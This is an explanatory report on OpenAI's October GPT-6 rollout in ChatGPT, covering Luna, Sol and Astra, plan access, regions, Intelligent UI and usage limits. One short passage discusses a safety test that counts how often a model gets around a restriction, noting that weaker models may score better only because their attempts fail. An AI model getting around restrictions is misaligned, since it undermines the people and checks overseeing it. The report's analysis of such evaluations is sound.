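News reports gave slightly different dates because of time zones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026) at 9:40 a.m. on 8 October in Beijing, when it was still the evening of 7 October in California. The article dated the announcement 8 October and said Free and Go would follow a day later, which readers could take to mean 9 October. The DoNews reporter 杨 (2026), in *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*, gave both dates in US time, matching OpenAI's. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*, published on 8 October, said free users would get the update that day.

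The release note gives no reason for the one-day gap. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI figures reported by 凤凰网, and most of them do not pay. Starting with subscribers would have given OpenAI a day to catch faults before the much larger group of free users got access.

OpenAI titled its announcement "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone", but the release note covers only people on one of the six plans. It does not mention people who use ChatGPT without signing in, whom OpenAI had included in its schedule for GPT-5.1 a year earlier.

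### What changed for subscribers, and what stayed the same

Many subscribers got GPT-6 Sol automatically. OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" in ChatGPT's menu to GPT-6 at the same thinking level, so a Plus subscriber using Latest at High would have got GPT-6 at High. People who had specifically selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it, since OpenAI did not retire the older models. Some Plus subscribers with full access to GPT-6 could therefore still have been using GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-October.

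The Pro thinking level continued to run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI improved it separately on 16 October, announcing faster responses from GPT-6 Pro and better use of plugins and other tools. GPT-6 Pro could also now divide a task among several agents working in parallel, and the user could follow each agent's progress in the conversation. Eligible Pro users got the update first, and access in company workspaces depended on each workspace's settings.

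Work and Codex kept the models they already had, so Plus subscribers still had to leave Chat to use Astra. OpenAI next changed the model list in those two modes on 26 October, adding GPT-6.1 Terra for Plus and above. Some Plus and Pro users then saw Terra at Medium replace GPT-6.1 Sol at Light among the default settings in Work, which gave them a smaller model with more time to reason.

ChatGPT Voice also had its own schedule. On 15 October OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live-1.1, a model for spoken conversation, along with a mini version called Quip. People who spoke to ChatGPT that week may therefore have been using a different model from the one that answered their typed questions.

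### Company and university workspaces

OpenAI said that availability on Enterprise depended on administrators' settings, so a member might have seen nothing new on 7 October even if the rollout had reached their company. OpenAI did not say in the release note whether GPT-6 Sol was on or off by default. Astra had been off by default on Enterprise in September.

According to OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6.1 Sol, published a week before the October rollout, administrators can enable that model for the whole workspace or only for people with a particular custom role. This kind of control lets a company give a model to its engineers but not its sales staff, so colleagues may see different models in their menus.

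OpenAI also warned that Enterprise customers might keep seeing the old model menu until the new controls reached their workspace. The release note includes a condition about administrators only for Enterprise, but the help article says administrators may restrict models in Business workspaces too.

The note of 7 October does not mention Edu, which may mean that Edu workspaces had to wait. OpenAI named Edu alongside Enterprise when it released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Those releases were for Work and Codex, but they suggest that OpenAI lists Edu when it means to include it.

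Alternatively, OpenAI may have been treating Edu as a kind of Enterprise workspace and not thought to name it. The help article's table of plans has no row for Edu, and the article refers readers to a joint article on Enterprise and Edu for details. Neither page gives a date for GPT-6 Sol in Chat on Edu, so it is unclear whether Edu members got it in October.

Some people at universities use plans other than Edu. On 15 October OpenAI opened applications for a programme that gives approved life sciences labs at US universities up to 30 free Business seats for up to a year. Researchers with those seats come under the Business rules, whatever their university has arranged for other staff and students.

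### Countries, data residency and features missing in Europe

OpenAI described the October rollout as global, which is best read as every country and territory on its published list of places where it offers ChatGPT. OpenAI states this rule for GPT-5.6, which had no country list of its own, and says that eligible users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and the United Arab Emirates could use it. The help article does not repeat the rule for GPT-6, but it very likely applied, because the October note names no excluded country and OpenAI names exclusions in other entries.

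A free user in Germany was therefore probably due to get GPT-6 Luna on the same schedule as one in Ohio. OpenAI did not open ChatGPT in any new country with this release.

Organisations may face a further restriction, wherever their staff are. Some need their data stored in a particular region, which OpenAI calls data residency. Inference residency concerns the location of the computers that run the model. OpenAI says support for inference residency varies by product and region and is separate from country availability.

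OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Terra did not support inference residency in the United Arab Emirates, and that this restriction depended on where the model runs, not where the user is. A Plus subscriber in Dubai could therefore still use Terra, but a company whose workspace required processing in the Emirates could not, even for an employee in London.

The 7 October note lists no such exception for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. This does not guarantee support in every region, and OpenAI tells customers to check the residency documentation for their own configuration. Administrators who cannot find GPT-6 in a workspace with residency requirements can check both that documentation and the model permissions.

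In September, OpenAI withheld dots, its agents, from Pro subscribers in much of Europe, but those subscribers could still use Astra, the model behind dots, in Chat, Work and Codex. The absence of dots and some other features that autumn may have given the impression that Europeans were behind on GPT-6 too.

Other features were limited to the United States. On 2 October OpenAI extended Finances, which connects ChatGPT to a person's bank accounts, to Free and Go users there. On 28 October it began letting American Pro users exchange text messages with their dots. A free user in France therefore had fewer features than a free user in the US, but according to the October note, both got the same model.

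### How far Luna is below Sol and Astra

The most impressive published results are Astra's, so it is hard to tell how much the difference in size between Luna, Sol and Astra matters in use.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the tests have little room to measure further improvement. The tests could still show how far a smaller model falls short, but Astra's scores alone don't indicate how well Luna performs.

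Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, gave Astra 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Astra took about 22 minutes and cost $6.24 per task, more than three quarters of the monthly price of Go. These tasks are much harder than most questions people type into ChatGPT, so an ordinary answer would cost far less. Even so, the cost helps explain why OpenAI did not give Astra to everyone.

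OpenAI advertises "near-Astra intelligence" for GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model that ChatGPT users could choose in Work and Codex but not in Chat. The GPT-6 Sol that subscribers had in Chat may also be close to Astra on many questions, but the advertisement does not establish that.

杨 reported a more relevant test from the October announcement. On a set of everyday agent tasks, GPT-6 at the Extra High thinking level scored better overall than GPT-5.6 at the same level, and it began answering about as soon as GPT-5.6 did at Medium. Only Pro, Business and Enterprise users get this improvement, because Plus does not include Extra High, and Free and Go include neither Extra High nor GPT-6.

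杨 also gives results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same test, but it is a safety test and cannot replace a test of ability. If a test counts how often a model gets around a restriction, a weaker model may score better simply because its attempts fail.

The best available comparison of Sol and Luna comes from the previous generation. GPT-5.6 Luna came fairly close to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August test of factual errors. If the GPT-6 versions are similarly close, many people would struggle to tell them apart on a question about tenancy law or a drug's side effects. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had tuned both GPT-6 models for everyday conversation, which may also make them more alike in tone.

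The difference is probably larger on problems that take many steps, where an early mistake spoils every step after it. Subscribers also have more control over how long the model reasons than free users get from the Think button, so a test that gave Sol and Luna equal reasoning time would understate the gap between plans.

### Is Luna a frontier model?

Describing the October release as "a frontier model for free users" would be wrong in the usual sense of "frontier model", which in AI is a model among the most capable in existence. On 8 October OpenAI already offered Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, all of which it placed above GPT-6 Luna in size or capability.

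OpenAI's own wording is more careful. On the Swedish version of its website, OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna bring groundbreaking ("banbrytande") intelligence to everyday work, with different balances between capability and cost. Both parts of that description are fair. Luna belongs to the newest generation and probably benefits from some of the same research as Astra, and OpenAI openly says that it gave up some capability to make a cheaper model.

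Some press coverage missed this distinction. Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026) said OpenAI had expanded access to its "flagship GPT-6 model". The flagship was Astra, but the mistake is understandable because OpenAI uses the name GPT-6 for the whole family.

Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, and Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*, correctly reported that the release reached every plan. Their headlines did not mention that free users were getting a different model from subscribers.

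### Did free users get GPT-6 Luna at all?

Two OpenAI help pages cast doubt on the rollout to free users. The help article on models, last edited around 3 December, and the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, edited on 1 or 2 December, both list the older GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users.

| Date | OpenAI page | Model for free users |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Announcement of the new free default | GPT-5.6 Luna |
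| 7 October | ChatGPT release notes | GPT-6 Luna, starting on 8 October |
| 1 or 2 December | *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| About 3 December | Help article on models | GPT-5.6 Luna |

One explanation is that the help pages are out of date. Parts of the article on models clearly are, since it still describes the change of free model that OpenAI announced in August as under way, and its sections on regions and safeguards discuss only GPT-5.6. The FAQ was edited recently, but this is weak evidence that it is correct, because an editor may have changed the instructions for the Think button without checking the name of the model.

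But the article's text cannot all date from August. It names GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free or Go nine times and never mentions GPT-6 Luna. One of those nine statements is in an answer that also covers GPT-6.2, the update that subscribers began to get in November. Another contrasts paid users, who were getting GPT-6, with Free and Go users, who had GPT-5.6 Luna, so someone must have written or revised that passage after OpenAI had prepared the GPT-6 release.

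The staggered rollout could explain this. The passage would have been correct on 7 October, when only the paid plans had started to receive GPT-6 and free users were still on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have written it for that day and never revised it for 8 October. Later editors could then have added GPT-6.2 for subscribers without correcting sentences that had been wrong for weeks. The FAQ may have the same origin, as both pages are in the same help centre.

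The rollout to free users may also have been incomplete in December. In the release note, OpenAI said only that it would start on 8 October, and the company was still telling some paying users that GPT-6 might not have reached them. But eight weeks would be a long time for a change that OpenAI had announced worldwide, and an article describing a half-finished rollout would probably also mention the new model.

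OpenAI could also have started the free rollout and then reversed it, perhaps because of faults or cost. Nothing in its release notes up to 30 October suggests this, and they are detailed enough to include a new way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam. But companies do not always announce when they withdraw something, and those notes would not cover a reversal in November.

The October news reports are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. An article from 8 October is good evidence of what OpenAI had announced, but it cannot show which model free accounts had two months later. Free users cannot easily check either, because their menu does not show the model, and chatbots often answer wrongly when asked which model they are.

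Intelligent UI comes with GPT-6 in Chat, so a free account that gets a working bill splitter inside an answer is probably using GPT-6 Luna. This indirect check is limited because ChatGPT already had some interactive features before October, including flashcards, which had been available on every plan since 22 September. A positive result on one account also would not show that the rollout had reached all the others.

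OpenAI's statements alone are not enough to settle the conflict. Most likely, GPT-6 Luna began reaching Free and Go users on 8 October, as announced, and OpenAI failed to update its help pages. The start of the rollout is more certain than its completion, because the release note is specific about the start but does not mention completion.

If the help pages were right instead, free users in December would have had a smaller model than subscribers, and one a generation older, and "GPT-6 for everyone" would have been untrue at that point. A dated statement from OpenAI naming the current free model would settle the question.

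## What Intelligent UI does and who can use it

With Intelligent UI, ChatGPT's answers can include side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, bill splitters and games, according to OpenAI. The company showed the feature to journalists on 7 October. Wheatley (2026) described two of the demonstrations in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. In one, someone asked how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle, and ChatGPT broke down the design, with pictures of the main parts and buttons for learning more about them. In the other, a user planning a lamb roast got pictures of the dishes and a recipe that recalculated the ingredients for a different number of guests.

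### From question to interface

ChatGPT chooses the initial format of an answer without needing a special prompt. 杨 reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 to judge how to arrange information, when interactive elements would help and when text is enough. A question about the capital of Peru needs a one-word answer, while for a road trip, ChatGPT might map the stops and mark the places worth a detour. Users who get plain text can ask ChatGPT to rework the answer into an interactive version.

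The model then builds the interface by selecting ready-made components from a library, such as buttons, input boxes and charts, arranging them and filling them with content for the question. This is probably faster and gives more consistent results than writing each interface from scratch, but the model can build only what the library allows.

A program called a compiler turns the model's output into a working interface and displays parts of it while the model is still writing. Someone comparing three phone contracts might see the first rows of a table before ChatGPT has finished the last.

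OpenAI says it judged the resulting answers on clarity, usefulness and completeness. These aims can conflict, since a comparison of ten phones on twenty features is more complete than one of three phones on five, but much harder to read. An answer can also do well on all three criteria and still contain a wrong number, so they don't replace a test of accuracy.

### How a bill splitter might work

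Suppose four friends have a $180 dinner, including $40 of wine that one of them did not drink. They want to leave a 20% tip, and one of them asks ChatGPT what each person owes.

A text answer would give the result once. The food costs $140, or $35 per person, and the wine adds $13.33 for each of the three drinkers. With the tip, the drinkers owe $58 each and the fourth friend owes $42. If the group then decides on a 15% tip, someone would have to send another message or redo the sum.

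With Intelligent UI, ChatGPT could instead produce a form with boxes for the food, the wine, the tip and the number of people sharing each. It would fill in the figures from the question and connect the boxes to a formula. The user could then change the tip to 15% and see the amounts change to $55.58 and $40.25 without asking another question.

This is most useful when people don't yet know all the numbers or want to try several, and less useful when they need one result and will never use the tool again.

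An interactive tool also makes some mistakes harder to notice. A text answer often shows the calculation, but a form may show only the boxes and the total. If ChatGPT divided the wine among all four friends, the form would still look right and would repeat the mistake every time someone changed a number. Checking one simple case by hand is a good precaution before relying on the tool.

Some tools depend on assumptions that users may not think to check. For example, someone who asks for a savings calculator might enter $200 a month for ten years at 5% interest. With deposits at the end of each month and interest added monthly, the total would be about $31,060. If the calculator treated each year's savings as a single $2,400 deposit at the end of the year, the total would be about $30,190, which is $870 less. Both methods are valid, so a well-designed calculator would show which one it uses.

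The lamb recipe has a similar weakness, because twice as many guests need twice the potatoes but not twice the roasting time. 杨 reported that OpenAI also showed a recipe next to a cooking timetable. A tool of that kind would need to adjust the quantities and the cooking times differently.

### Answers that begin before the thinking ends

GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still reasoning, searching the web or using another tool, and it adds findings as they arrive without being asked. Reasoning models had usually finished reasoning before they wrote anything, so a hard question could mean a long wait.

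OpenAI released this change alongside Intelligent UI, but text-only answers can start early too. OpenAI's help article lists the same plan, device and thinking-level restrictions for both features.

杨 reported that GPT-6 Instant began answering 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant in OpenAI's test of questions that needed a web search. If the older model took five seconds to begin, the new one would take 2.8 seconds.

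This figure measures only the wait before an answer begins, so GPT-6 could start sooner than GPT-5.6 but finish at the same time or later. It also doesn't measure whether the opening lines are useful, since an answer that begins by restating the question would still count as a faster start.

The saving may also vary widely from the average, depending on the question. Most of it could come from searches that need one page or from those that need twenty. The result does not apply to questions that need no search, which include much of what people ask a chatbot.

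It is also unclear whether free users get the same improvement. On paid plans, Instant runs on GPT-6 Sol, so the figure most likely describes Sol. But OpenAI also uses "Instant" in its help article for the everyday answers that Free and Go users get from Luna, so the name alone is not enough to identify which model OpenAI tested.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 at Extra High starts about as soon as GPT-5.6 did at Medium. A model that can write before it has finished thinking may start early even if its thinking takes as long as before.

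Starting early still helps with long answers, since people can read the first part while ChatGPT works on the rest. It is riskier when later findings change the conclusion. For example, someone who asks whether a museum is open on a public holiday might first read its usual hours, then learn a few seconds later that it closes on holidays. If they stopped reading after the first line, they would make a wasted trip.

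In its release note, OpenAI says that GPT-6 adds findings to what it has already written, but does not explain how the model handles a finding that contradicts the opening. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer to wait until ChatGPT has finished answering.

### Plans, devices and thinking levels

Access to Intelligent UI depends on a user's plan, app and chosen model. The table combines information from OpenAI's release note and help article.

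| How someone uses ChatGPT | Intelligent UI |
|---|---|
| Chat on the web | Yes |
| Mobile apps | Yes, after updating to the latest version |
| Older desktop apps for macOS and Windows | No; OpenAI tells users to use the web instead |
| New desktop app | Probably; OpenAI refers to "supported updated apps" without listing them |
| GPT-6 at Instant, Medium, High or Extra High | Yes, where the plan includes the level |
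| GPT-6 Pro | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, selected manually | No, because the feature comes with GPT-6 |
| Work and Codex | No; OpenAI released the feature for Chat |

Plus subscribers can use Intelligent UI at every thinking level they have, because their plan stops at High. Pro, Business and Enterprise users can't use it with GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT's largest model.

The release note does not explain this exclusion. One likely reason is that OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for the October release, while GPT-6 Pro was already in Chat and continued to use Astra. People who choose Pro for a difficult question may also care less about layout. A subscriber who wants both could probably ask GPT-6 Pro for the answer, then switch to High and ask for a chart of the results.

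Free and Go users have Intelligent UI only if their accounts did move to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's help pages leave in doubt.

The feature has no usage quota of its own. Asking ChatGPT to turn a text answer into a chart counts as another message towards any message limit on the plan. Moving a slider in a finished calculator should not count as a message if the calculation runs inside the interface, although OpenAI's help article does not discuss this case. Limits on other tools still apply, so an answer that depends on analysing an uploaded spreadsheet may use part of the allowance for files or data analysis.

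### The Simple setting

On the web, people who prefer plainer answers can reduce the visual elements by opening Personalization in ChatGPT's settings, then Visual answers, and choosing Simple. OpenAI warns that some visual elements may still appear and that the setting does not bring back the classic or text-only experience.

Users who want a text-only answer can try asking for one in their message. OpenAI says GPT-6 can still give ordinary text answers, but it describes no setting that makes every answer text-only. The lack of one could annoy people who copy answers into emails or notes, where an interactive chart won't work.

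Wheatley suggested that Intelligent UI might make ChatGPT more accessible, but noted that OpenAI's product manager, Aarush Selvan, had not said so directly. Diagrams and buttons may well help people who find long passages of text difficult. The benefit for blind people who use screen readers, which read the page aloud, depends on whether OpenAI has properly labelled the controls and described the pictures, since a badly labelled chart may be harder to use than a plain paragraph.

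### Early reactions

Altman said he had long looked forward to the update and, after using it, did not want to go back to the old Chat. As OpenAI's chief executive, he had an obvious interest in praising it. Selvan was more specific at the briefing, saying that for planning a recipe or a trip, or learning something, "the most helpful answers aren't just text."

Users might agree because, as Tom's Guide noted, even after a useful answer people often have to work out which parts apply to them and then ask another question. A tool that lets them enter their own details could save some of those follow-up messages, but it helps much less if it leaves out the one detail they care about.

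Wheatley did not consider the idea entirely original, since Google had introduced a similar feature with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, but found OpenAI's version more colourful and more reliant on graphics. That impression came from the company's briefing, where OpenAI chose the examples, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT picks a bad format or builds a faulty tool in daily use.

The clearest objection came from Karo (2026), a publisher who welcomed the feature as a user but worried in *OpenAI Just Turned AI Answers Into Tools* that it would make visiting the original source optional, even when ChatGPT cites it. For example, a website that explains mortgages may attract readers with a calculator. If ChatGPT builds one inside the answer, those readers have less reason to click the link.

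Karo supported this with Pew Research Center figures for March 2025. People clicked on a Google result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary, compared with 15% when it did not. However, the two groups of searches may have differed, because Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which people could answer without clicking anyway.

The Pew figures also cover summaries on a search page, not tools inside a chatbot, and they predate Intelligent UI by more than a year. They make Karo's worry plausible but don't show how much traffic this feature will take from publishers. Karo acknowledged the uncertainty and hoped someone would find a flaw in the argument. Sites that mainly offer a simple calculator or converter are probably most at risk, while sites with original reporting or data still offer something ChatGPT cannot build from a component library.

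### Does Luna build worse interfaces than Sol?

It is unclear whether free users get worse interfaces than subscribers. OpenAI's release note describes one Intelligent UI for all plans and mentions no components reserved for Sol, so a bill splitter could look the same from either model.

Any difference is more likely to appear in how the model chooses and connects the components. Splitting a bill takes a few lines of arithmetic, which Luna should handle well. A tool that compares renting with buying a home has to combine interest, tax, maintenance and changing prices, which gives a smaller model more chances to leave something out or get a formula wrong. The ready-made components would make both versions look equally polished, so a free user might not notice a mistake.

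A fair test would give both models the same requests several times and check each tool against answers worked out beforehand. It would also include questions that can be answered in a sentence, to see which model adds an unnecessary interface. Testers would need to record the thinking level on the paid account and whether they had pressed Think on the free one.

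## Usage limits on each plan

After the October rollout, people who typed only everyday questions into ChatGPT were unlikely to run out of messages on any plan. The remaining limits apply to file uploads and other tools, longer reasoning, GPT-6 Pro and agent tasks. OpenAI publishes numbers for only some of these limits.

The upload limits in the table come from OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, last updated around 27 November 2026. The Business figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, updated around 18 November. The Enterprise text limit comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a September page that predates the rollout. The other entries come from the main help article on models, which OpenAI revised around 3 December.

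| Plan | Everyday text in Chat | Longer reasoning | GPT-6 Pro messages | File uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Unlimited | Think button | None | 3 a day |
| Go | Unlimited | Think button | None | 80 per 3 hours |
| Plus | No limit stated | Medium and High; no number published | None | 80 per 3 hours |
| Pro | No limit stated | Medium to Extra High; no number published | Weekly limit; no number published | 80 per 3 hours |
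| Business Standard | "Virtually unlimited" at Instant | Medium to Extra High; no number published | 15 a month | 80 per 3 hours |
| Business Premium | "Virtually unlimited" at Instant | Medium to Extra High; no number published | 50 a week | 80 per 3 hours |
| Enterprise | "Virtually unlimited" on eligible models, or billed by use | Depends on agreement and settings | Depends on agreement and settings | 80 per 3 hours |

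Abuse safeguards apply on every plan, so OpenAI may temporarily restrict any account for misuse such as automated data extraction or account sharing.

### Free and Go

OpenAI removed the cap on text chats for both plans in August. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free plan from that month, the Think button had no separate limit either, unless the question involved files or other tools.

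File uploads are the clearest difference between Free and Go. OpenAI sets a general limit of 80 files every three hours, except on Free, which gets three a day. The 80-file limit should therefore apply to Go, although OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, updated around 8 October, says only that Go has "higher limits" than Free. OpenAI may lower both numbers at busy times. Failed uploads sometimes count too, so a free user could lose a third of the day's allowance to one failed upload.

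OpenAI also caps image creation and data analysis on the Free plan but gives no numbers. ChatGPT shows users when they have reached a limit and when they can try again. Engadget wrote that free users had a single weekly limit, which conflicts with the daily limit on uploads. Engadget was probably describing the allowance for Work and Codex.

OpenAI's pages conflict on whether Go has higher voice limits than Free. The October article on Go gives both plans the same limits, while the pricing page lists "more voice chats" as a benefit of Go. The pricing page is probably newer, but the available version is a copy from around November on an unofficial site.

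That copy also lists GPT-6 Luna, not GPT-5.6 Luna, as the free model. This supports OpenAI's October announcement over the help pages that still list the older model. OpenAI wrote in late October that GPT-6 Luna was not available in regular conversations, but this is weak evidence because it wrote the same about GPT-6 Sol, which subscribers were already using there under the name GPT-6.

Free users can't open Work on the web or on phones, but Engadget reported that they had limited use of it in the desktop app, which matches the pricing text.

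### How much fits in one conversation

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In June, OpenAI gave the Free plan a window of 27,000 tokens for Instant, enough for about 12 pages of the user's text. The November copy lists the same figures for Free. For Business, it lists 54,000 tokens for Instant, or about 40 pages, and 256,000 tokens for reasoning.

Doubling the context window more than triples the space for the user's text because the window also holds ChatGPT's own instructions, saved memories and reasoning. If these take up the same amount of space on both plans, they would use roughly 15,000 tokens, more than half of the free plan's window.

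The 27,000-token figure is higher than the one OpenAI gave in spring for GPT-5.5 Instant on Free, perhaps because the earlier figure excluded some of the overhead. The spring figures for Plus and Pro may therefore not be comparable with the newer ones, and may not apply to GPT-6.

Free users whose conversation fills the context window can start a new chat immediately. ChatGPT may offer to carry over a summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a draft. OpenAI suggests pasting the passage that still needs work into the new chat.

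Work and Codex can handle much longer material than Chat. In both, GPT-6.1 Sol has a default context window of 500,000 tokens, about 18 times the window free users get in Chat. A Plus subscriber may therefore do better in Work when asking about a very long report, even if the question is simple.

### Reasoning limits on paid plans

OpenAI does not publish how many messages subscribers can send at Medium, High or Extra High. When subscribers reach the limit, ChatGPT may continue with another available model, and it shows when the limit resets if that time is available. OpenAI's support staff will not reset the limit.

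The December help article promises unlimited everyday text only to Free and Go. Plus probably has it too, because the pricing copy describes Plus as "everything in Go" with additions. OpenAI does not make clear whether a Plus subscriber can use GPT-6 Sol at Instant without limit or would eventually drop to a smaller model.

Business users can use their reasoning allowance unintentionally, because ChatGPT may add reasoning to a difficult question even when they have selected Instant. OpenAI says this can count towards the reasoning limit. Users can change this behaviour with the Higher intelligence setting. Plus and Pro users do not have this problem on the web, where OpenAI has removed the setting.

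Paid plans can also include audio uploads, but GPT-6 at Instant only accepts recordings of up to six minutes. ChatGPT may process a longer recording in sections if data analysis is available, though OpenAI warns that very long ones may time out. GPT-6.2 cannot transcribe uploaded recordings, so subscribers using it need to switch back to GPT-6 first.

### GPT-6 Pro messages

OpenAI publishes exact GPT-6 Pro limits only for the Business plan. A Standard seat includes 15 messages a month, and a Premium seat includes 50 a week, or roughly 14 times as many per month. Messages to the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro count toward the same limits.

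OpenAI confirms that the Pro plan has a weekly limit but gives no number. In June, its pricing page said the Pro plans offered "5x or 20x more usage" than Plus. Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026), a buying guide, reports that by October OpenAI had stopped publishing those multiples and fixed message counts for GPT-6 Pro. This makes it hard to tell before subscribing whether Pro 100 offers enough messages or Pro 200 is worth twice the price.

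What happens at the limit depends on the version of Pro:

- On Pro 100, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one weekly allowance. Once it runs out, the subscriber has to wait or use a model outside that allowance.
- On Pro 200, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 at Medium. The subscriber can still choose GPT-5.6 Sol Pro while its separate daily allowance lasts.
- For Pro 500, OpenAI's help article describes no specific fallback.

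Pro 200 may not automatically select the best option available. Subscribers with reasoning allowance left can choose GPT-6 at Extra High, which uses a newer model and more reasoning than the automatic choice.

### Why Work and Codex have their own allowance

In Work and Codex, OpenAI deducts usage according to the model, the size of the task and the amount of reasoning. OpenAI says a fixed number of messages is an unreliable measure in these modes because one message may need far more computing than another. A question in Chat usually produces one answer, but a request in Work or Codex can make the model read dozens of files, run programs and check its own results.

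OpenAI does not explain why Chat is outside this system, but the separation means a long coding task doesn't stop someone from asking ordinary questions in Chat.

The table gives OpenAI's estimates for a Plus subscriber, taken from an undated guide. The guide mentions GPT-6.2, so it was probably last edited in November or later. A local message is a request that runs on the user's computer. For comparison, the last column gives the price OpenAI charged some Enterprise customers around late October.

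| Model in Work and Codex | Local messages per five hours on Plus | Enterprise price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 | $0.50 |

At the top of the estimated ranges, users can send 20 times as many messages with Luna as with GPT-6 Sol, which matches the difference in price. Astra costs five times as much as Sol, but users can send an estimated just under a third as many messages with it. The number of messages also depends on the size of the task, so the highest estimate for each model is about nine or ten times the lowest.

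The models share one allowance, so a subscriber who uses half of it on Astra has half left for the others. Tasks that run on OpenAI's computers may use it faster. OpenAI also sets a weekly limit, but does not publish its size, and someone who reaches the five-hour limit several times a day may have to stop before the end of the week.

OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit in the summer and restored it for Plus in late August. 9to5Mac quoted the company as saying that the limit evened out the load on its computers and let it keep the weekly allowance generous. Pro subscribers and Business Premium seats currently have no five-hour limit. Go has a monthly Codex allowance, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*.

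Subscribers who use up their allowance can wait for it to reset or, if eligible, buy credits. Some can also restore it early with a saved reset, such as the two OpenAI gave out during the Astra delay. Selected Plus and Pro accounts also have Luna Reserve, which lets them continue in Work or Codex with Luna.

Subscribers running low on Astra usage may also be able to lower Astra's reasoning level. OpenAI says that Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High, and that more reasoning does not always improve results.

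### The increases of 29 October

On 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 but left it unchanged on Plus. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised more usage on Business Premium but did not say how much.

Pro 200 subscribers had two different allowances. On 29 September, OpenAI emailed some of them to announce a reduction, which it cancelled a month later. OpenAI doubled the lower allowance to match the higher one. Subscribers on the higher allowance, who had faced the cut, kept what they had.

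The October doubling did not apply to GPT-6 Pro in Chat. OpenAI left the weekly message limits unchanged on Pro 100 and Pro 500, and on Pro 200 it raised the lower limit to match the higher one.

### One day of use on four plans

Suppose a student uses Chat to ask 60 short questions, work on three hard problems and upload five PDFs. The student starts with full allowances and, for the hard problems, chooses the strongest option on the plan.

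| Plan | 60 short questions | Three hard problems | Five PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Luna, no limit | Luna with Think | Stops after the third |
| Go | Luna, no limit | Luna with Think | No stop expected |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol at Instant | GPT-6 Sol at High | No stop expected |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol at Instant | GPT-6 Pro, within the weekly limit | No stop expected |

On Free, the student cannot upload the fourth PDF that day. Combining the files beforehand or pasting in the relevant passages would avoid the limit. The conversation may also fill the context window. If each short question and its answer take 300 tokens, 60 such exchanges take 18,000 tokens, or two thirds of the free window, before counting the PDFs or ChatGPT's overhead. Starting a new chat for each subject would help.

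Go solves the upload problem for $8 a month, but the student still has to rely on Luna for the hard problems.

On Plus, the student is unlikely to reach the reasoning limit, although OpenAI doesn't publish the current figure. Three hard problems a day come to 21 a week, and Plus allowed 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025. The student could also use Astra in Work, where three problems with one follow-up question each would take six messages. That is just above the lowest estimate of the allowance for a five-hour period, so large tasks might use it up.

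The Pro student would send 21 GPT-6 Pro messages a week if each problem took one message. OpenAI hasn't published enough information to tell whether Pro 100 allows that many. A Business Premium seat would allow all 21, with 29 left over. On Business Standard, the same student would use up the monthly allowance in five days.

### What each plan rations

The Free plan mainly limits tools and model size. Users can ask as many text questions as they like, but only with Luna, the small model, and a few documents can use up the day's uploads. The Go plan has looser limits on tools but uses the same model, so it suits someone with many files and fairly easy questions.

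Moving from Go to Plus does not raise the published upload rate. The extra $12 a month mainly buys a larger model, more control over reasoning and more use of Work and Codex. Plus still caps reasoning at High and does not include Astra in Chat.

Pro removes those two restrictions but limits the number of messages to GPT-6 Pro. Business Standard does the same, with a published and fairly small allowance, so it is a poor substitute for Pro for anyone who needs GPT-6 Pro every day.

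Enterprise customers whose agreements charge by the token are limited mainly by their budget. At OpenAI's standard rates, a problem with 10,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.22 with GPT-6 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Pro. A higher reasoning level can make the model use more tokens, though the price per token stays the same. These customers also pay for Instant, so even short questions add to the bill.

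## Safety tests of the free model and the November update for paying plans

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published on 7 October, contains the main safety results for the two October models. One group of tests covers only users under 18. According to press reports on the card, GPT-6 Luna, the model for Free and Go, did worse on two of those tests than GPT-5.6 Luna, which it was due to replace.

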